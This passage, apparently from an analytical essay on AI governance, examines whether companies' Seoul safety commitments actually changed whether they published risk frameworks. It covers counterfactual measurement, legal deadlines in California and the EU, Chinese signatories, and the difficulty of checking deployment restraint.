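None of these studies estimates what companies would have done without their promises, so a high score doesn't show that the promises had much effect. Suppose one company does 80% of what it promised but would have done 75% anyway, while another does 40% but would otherwise have done only 10%. The first scores twice as high, but the promises changed the second company's behaviour six times as much. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report their progress after six months, partly to clarify whether they changed anything.

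Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul promise, so the promise can't explain why they first wrote one. As a rough estimate, that leaves at most ten of the 20 signatories that published because of the promise. Some of those ten may have published because of the law. California requires large developers to publish frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice asks for them too. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

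Among five Chinese companies, signing the Seoul promise made no visible difference to whether they published a framework, though five is too few to prove much. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have published no framework. The three Chinese companies that did sign, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, had not published one by December 2025 either. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

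None of these trackers can properly test the more demanding Seoul promise, not to deploy a model whose risks a company can't control. An outsider would need to know which models a company had held back, how dangerous they were and who had wanted to release them. California's law may eventually produce some of this evidence, because a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.
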